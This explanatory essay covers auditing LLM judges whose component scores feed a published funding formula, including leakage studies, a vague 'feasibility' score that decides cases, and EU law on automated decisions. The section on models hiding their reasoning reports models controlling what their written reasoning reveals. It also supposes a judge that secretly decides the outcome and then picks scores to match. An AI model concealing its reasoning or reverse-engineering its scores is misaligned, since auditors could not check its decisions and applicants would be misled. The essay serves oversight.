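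*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement with reference labels isn't enough. The study examined models that score 112 visible features in a bird photograph and then name one of 200 species. The best ordinary classifier, given the features that a person had marked in each photo, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Two widely used concept models reached 73% and 77%. The marks contain mistakes, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the gap is large.

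The training labels explain much of this. They are the same for every photo of a species, and they matched what people had marked in individual photos only 82% of the time, partly because a leg or tail is often out of view. Yet the models' feature scores were about 95% accurate when measured against those labels. Apparently the models recognised the species and filled in its usual features, including some that the photo didn't show.

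The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that a feature referred to. In one of the two models, the feature's score fell by only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19% of cases, because this model also has an internal path to its answer that bypasses the scores.

The city's code has no such route, since it reads only the three scores. But its judge could recognise a type of applicant, such as a well-run charity, and fill in the scores that such groups usually get. A comparison with experts' scores would show close agreement as long as most charities fitted the type. Removing the lease from a charity's application and scoring it again would be much more likely to expose the habit.

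Restricting what the model could see helped in the bird example. When each feature score could use only a small patch of the photo, the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy obtainable from the human marks. This supports showing a judge only the budget pages when asking about cost realism. The restriction only partly solved the problem, because scores for wings and tails often still came from patches showing the head.

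Asking for yes/no findings also leaves less room for leakage. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101), while a yes or no carries at most one. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), switching to yes/no labels lowered accuracy to about 50% on data where the concepts were irrelevant by design, which is the correct result for such data. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information, so thirty yes/no questions about feasibility would still leave plenty of room for leakage.

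### Evidence from language models

Tests on language models have mostly looked at leakage between scores. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) had judge models rate texts on one quality at a time, such as relevance or fluency. They used human ratings to separate texts that were about equally good on every quality from texts that were much better or worse on the quality being judged than on the others. A judge that rated each quality independently should agree with people equally well on both groups.

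None of the ten models consistently judged only the quality it was asked to rate. GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall results, but when it rated news summaries, its correlation with human ratings was on average 0.20 lower for the uneven texts. Telling judges to ignore the other qualities didn't consistently help. Deleting irrelevant points from the judge's written reasoning before it gave a new score, which was tested on three models, reduced the average gap only from 0.17 to 0.15.

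A formula with several scores should be most useful for uneven applications. An application with an excellent idea and a hopeless budget needs a high score for the idea and a low one for the budget, but these results suggest that the judge will tend to score the two too close together.

The city could check for leakage about the outcome by adapting a measure from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The measure compares how well the model's concept scores predict an outcome with how well the true concept values do, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. The city has no true values, so it would have to use experts' scores. If the model's feasibility scores were better than the experts' at predicting which projects finished, the test couldn't show whether the scores were leaking or the model was a better judge of feasibility.

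An auditor can't detect leakage from accuracy alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

### An open formula with one vague score

Leakage is most harmful when one component is broad enough to hold the whole decision. Suppose the council defines feasibility as "how likely this project is to succeed", and every application on the shortlist scores 65 on need and 70 on cost realism. The published formula then becomes

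0.5 × 65 + 0.3 × feasibility + 0.2 × 70 ≥ 60

which is the same as feasibility ≥ 45. The city funds the projects that the model expects to succeed and refuses the rest. The weights are public and every sum is correct, but the model has made the decision in a single holistic judgment, and it may have counted need, the budget and the quality of the writing on the way.

Auditors can check whether one score determines most decisions by counting how many past decisions that score alone reproduces. If feasibility alone reproduces 95 out of 100, they should spend most of their time on feasibility. The council can then break feasibility into findings that a person can verify, such as whether the file contains a signed lease, and require a quotation for each one.

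But some of what people value is hard to write down as criteria, so a council that bans every vague score may lose part of what it wanted to fund. If it keeps one, it should give the score an accurate name, such as "overall impression", and a weight small enough that the score rarely decides a case.

### A pipeline with checkable steps

*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) describes a system that records more of its steps than most. It uses GPT-5 to carry out a method for finding which factors drive something complicated, such as a supply chain. The model proposes factors from different stakeholders' viewpoints, then rates how strongly one factor in each pair influences the other, from 0 to 3, and in which direction.

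Code adds up the influence each factor exerts and receives, then compares both sums with the average. A factor that exerts more than average and receives no more than average is "active", which makes it a promising lever. The other combinations give three more roles. Anyone can check a single rating, change it and recalculate the roles.

Pehlke and Jansen tested the system on clothing shipments from Shanghai to Scandinavia, which a Swedish institute had analysed with the same method in 2012. They ran the same prompt 100 times. On average the system found 55.5% of the institute's 26 factors, but individual runs ranged from 23% to 81%. When the system found a factor, it assigned the same role as the institute 57% of the time.

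Each of those runs left a complete and correct record of its arithmetic. The differences between runs came from the model's judgments, and the code amplified some of them, since a small change in a rating can push a factor over the average and into another role. The researchers fairly point out that human workshops vary in the same way, but someone who received only one of the 100 reports would not have known how different the next might be.

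The agreement figures may also be too high. Software counted two factors as the same if their descriptions were similar enough, and one broad factor from the model could match several of the institute's. GPT-5 also graded the reports, giving them an average of 93 out of 100, the same average as in the human study. These grades are weak evidence because GPT-5 was grading the work of a related model, and they measured whether the analysis was well formed, not whether it was right about shipping.

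In the final step, too, a model rather than code reads the results and writes a recommendation, naming the single best lever. To know whether the recommendation follows from the analysis, a reader has to compare the two.

### When models stop showing their reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before giving a score is becoming a less dependable way for an auditor to learn why it gave that score. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

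Recorded component judgments are useful to an auditor because the code must calculate the total from them. Even if a model leaves a consideration out of its written reasoning, it can only change the total by changing a score. An auditor can therefore work out which score decided the case even if the model wrote no reasoning.

The reason for the score becomes harder to find. A model that can answer a difficult question without writing out its reasoning could also silently decide whether an application deserves funding, then choose three scores whose total produces that decision. The experiments on gaming didn't detect a judge model deliberately adjusting its scores this way, but the log would look the same if one had.

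As written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will have to rely more on tests of behaviour, such as editing the lease and rerunning the judge. Findings that a person can check against the file, such as whether page 4 contains a signature, also become more valuable, because checking them doesn't require knowing how the model reached its answer.

### What European law asks for

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It protects individuals, so it doesn't cover most community groups applying for a grant, but it would apply if a city used the same formula to award housing aid to families.

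In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Dividing the work between a model that judges and code that decides therefore doesn't exempt the model's part from the law, and neither does adding an official who always approves the formula's result.

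The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

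Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits, when the decision seriously affects someone. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal didn't change Article 86, but it would delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how widely the article would apply in practice during any delay. The GDPR right that the Court described in 2025 doesn't depend on the Act's timetable.

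Suppose a family applies for housing aid under such a formula and scores 60, 50 and 60, for a total of 57. The published formula provides some of the information they can ask for.

| What the family can ask for | What the formula and scores provide | What the city still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How the city used their data | The weights, the line and the sum | A plain account of how the model turned their file into scores |
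| What would have changed the result | 6 more points on the first score, 10 on the second or 15 on the third | Which facts would have earned those points |
| What part the AI played | Which scores came from a model | Whether one broad score decided the case |
| A person to review the decision | Nothing | Someone with the authority to change a score |

In the second row, the formula falls furthest short of what it appears to offer. The Court spoke of changes in a person's data, but a score is the model's reading of that data. The formula can show a family that it needed exactly ten more points, but not whether a payslip or a doctor's letter would have earned them. To find that out, the city has to edit the file and run the model again.

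The requirement in the last row can easily be met on paper without a real review. A reviewer who only recalculates the total from the model's numbers will get 57 every time. To give the family a real review, someone has to read their file, score it without seeing the model's numbers, and be free to replace them.
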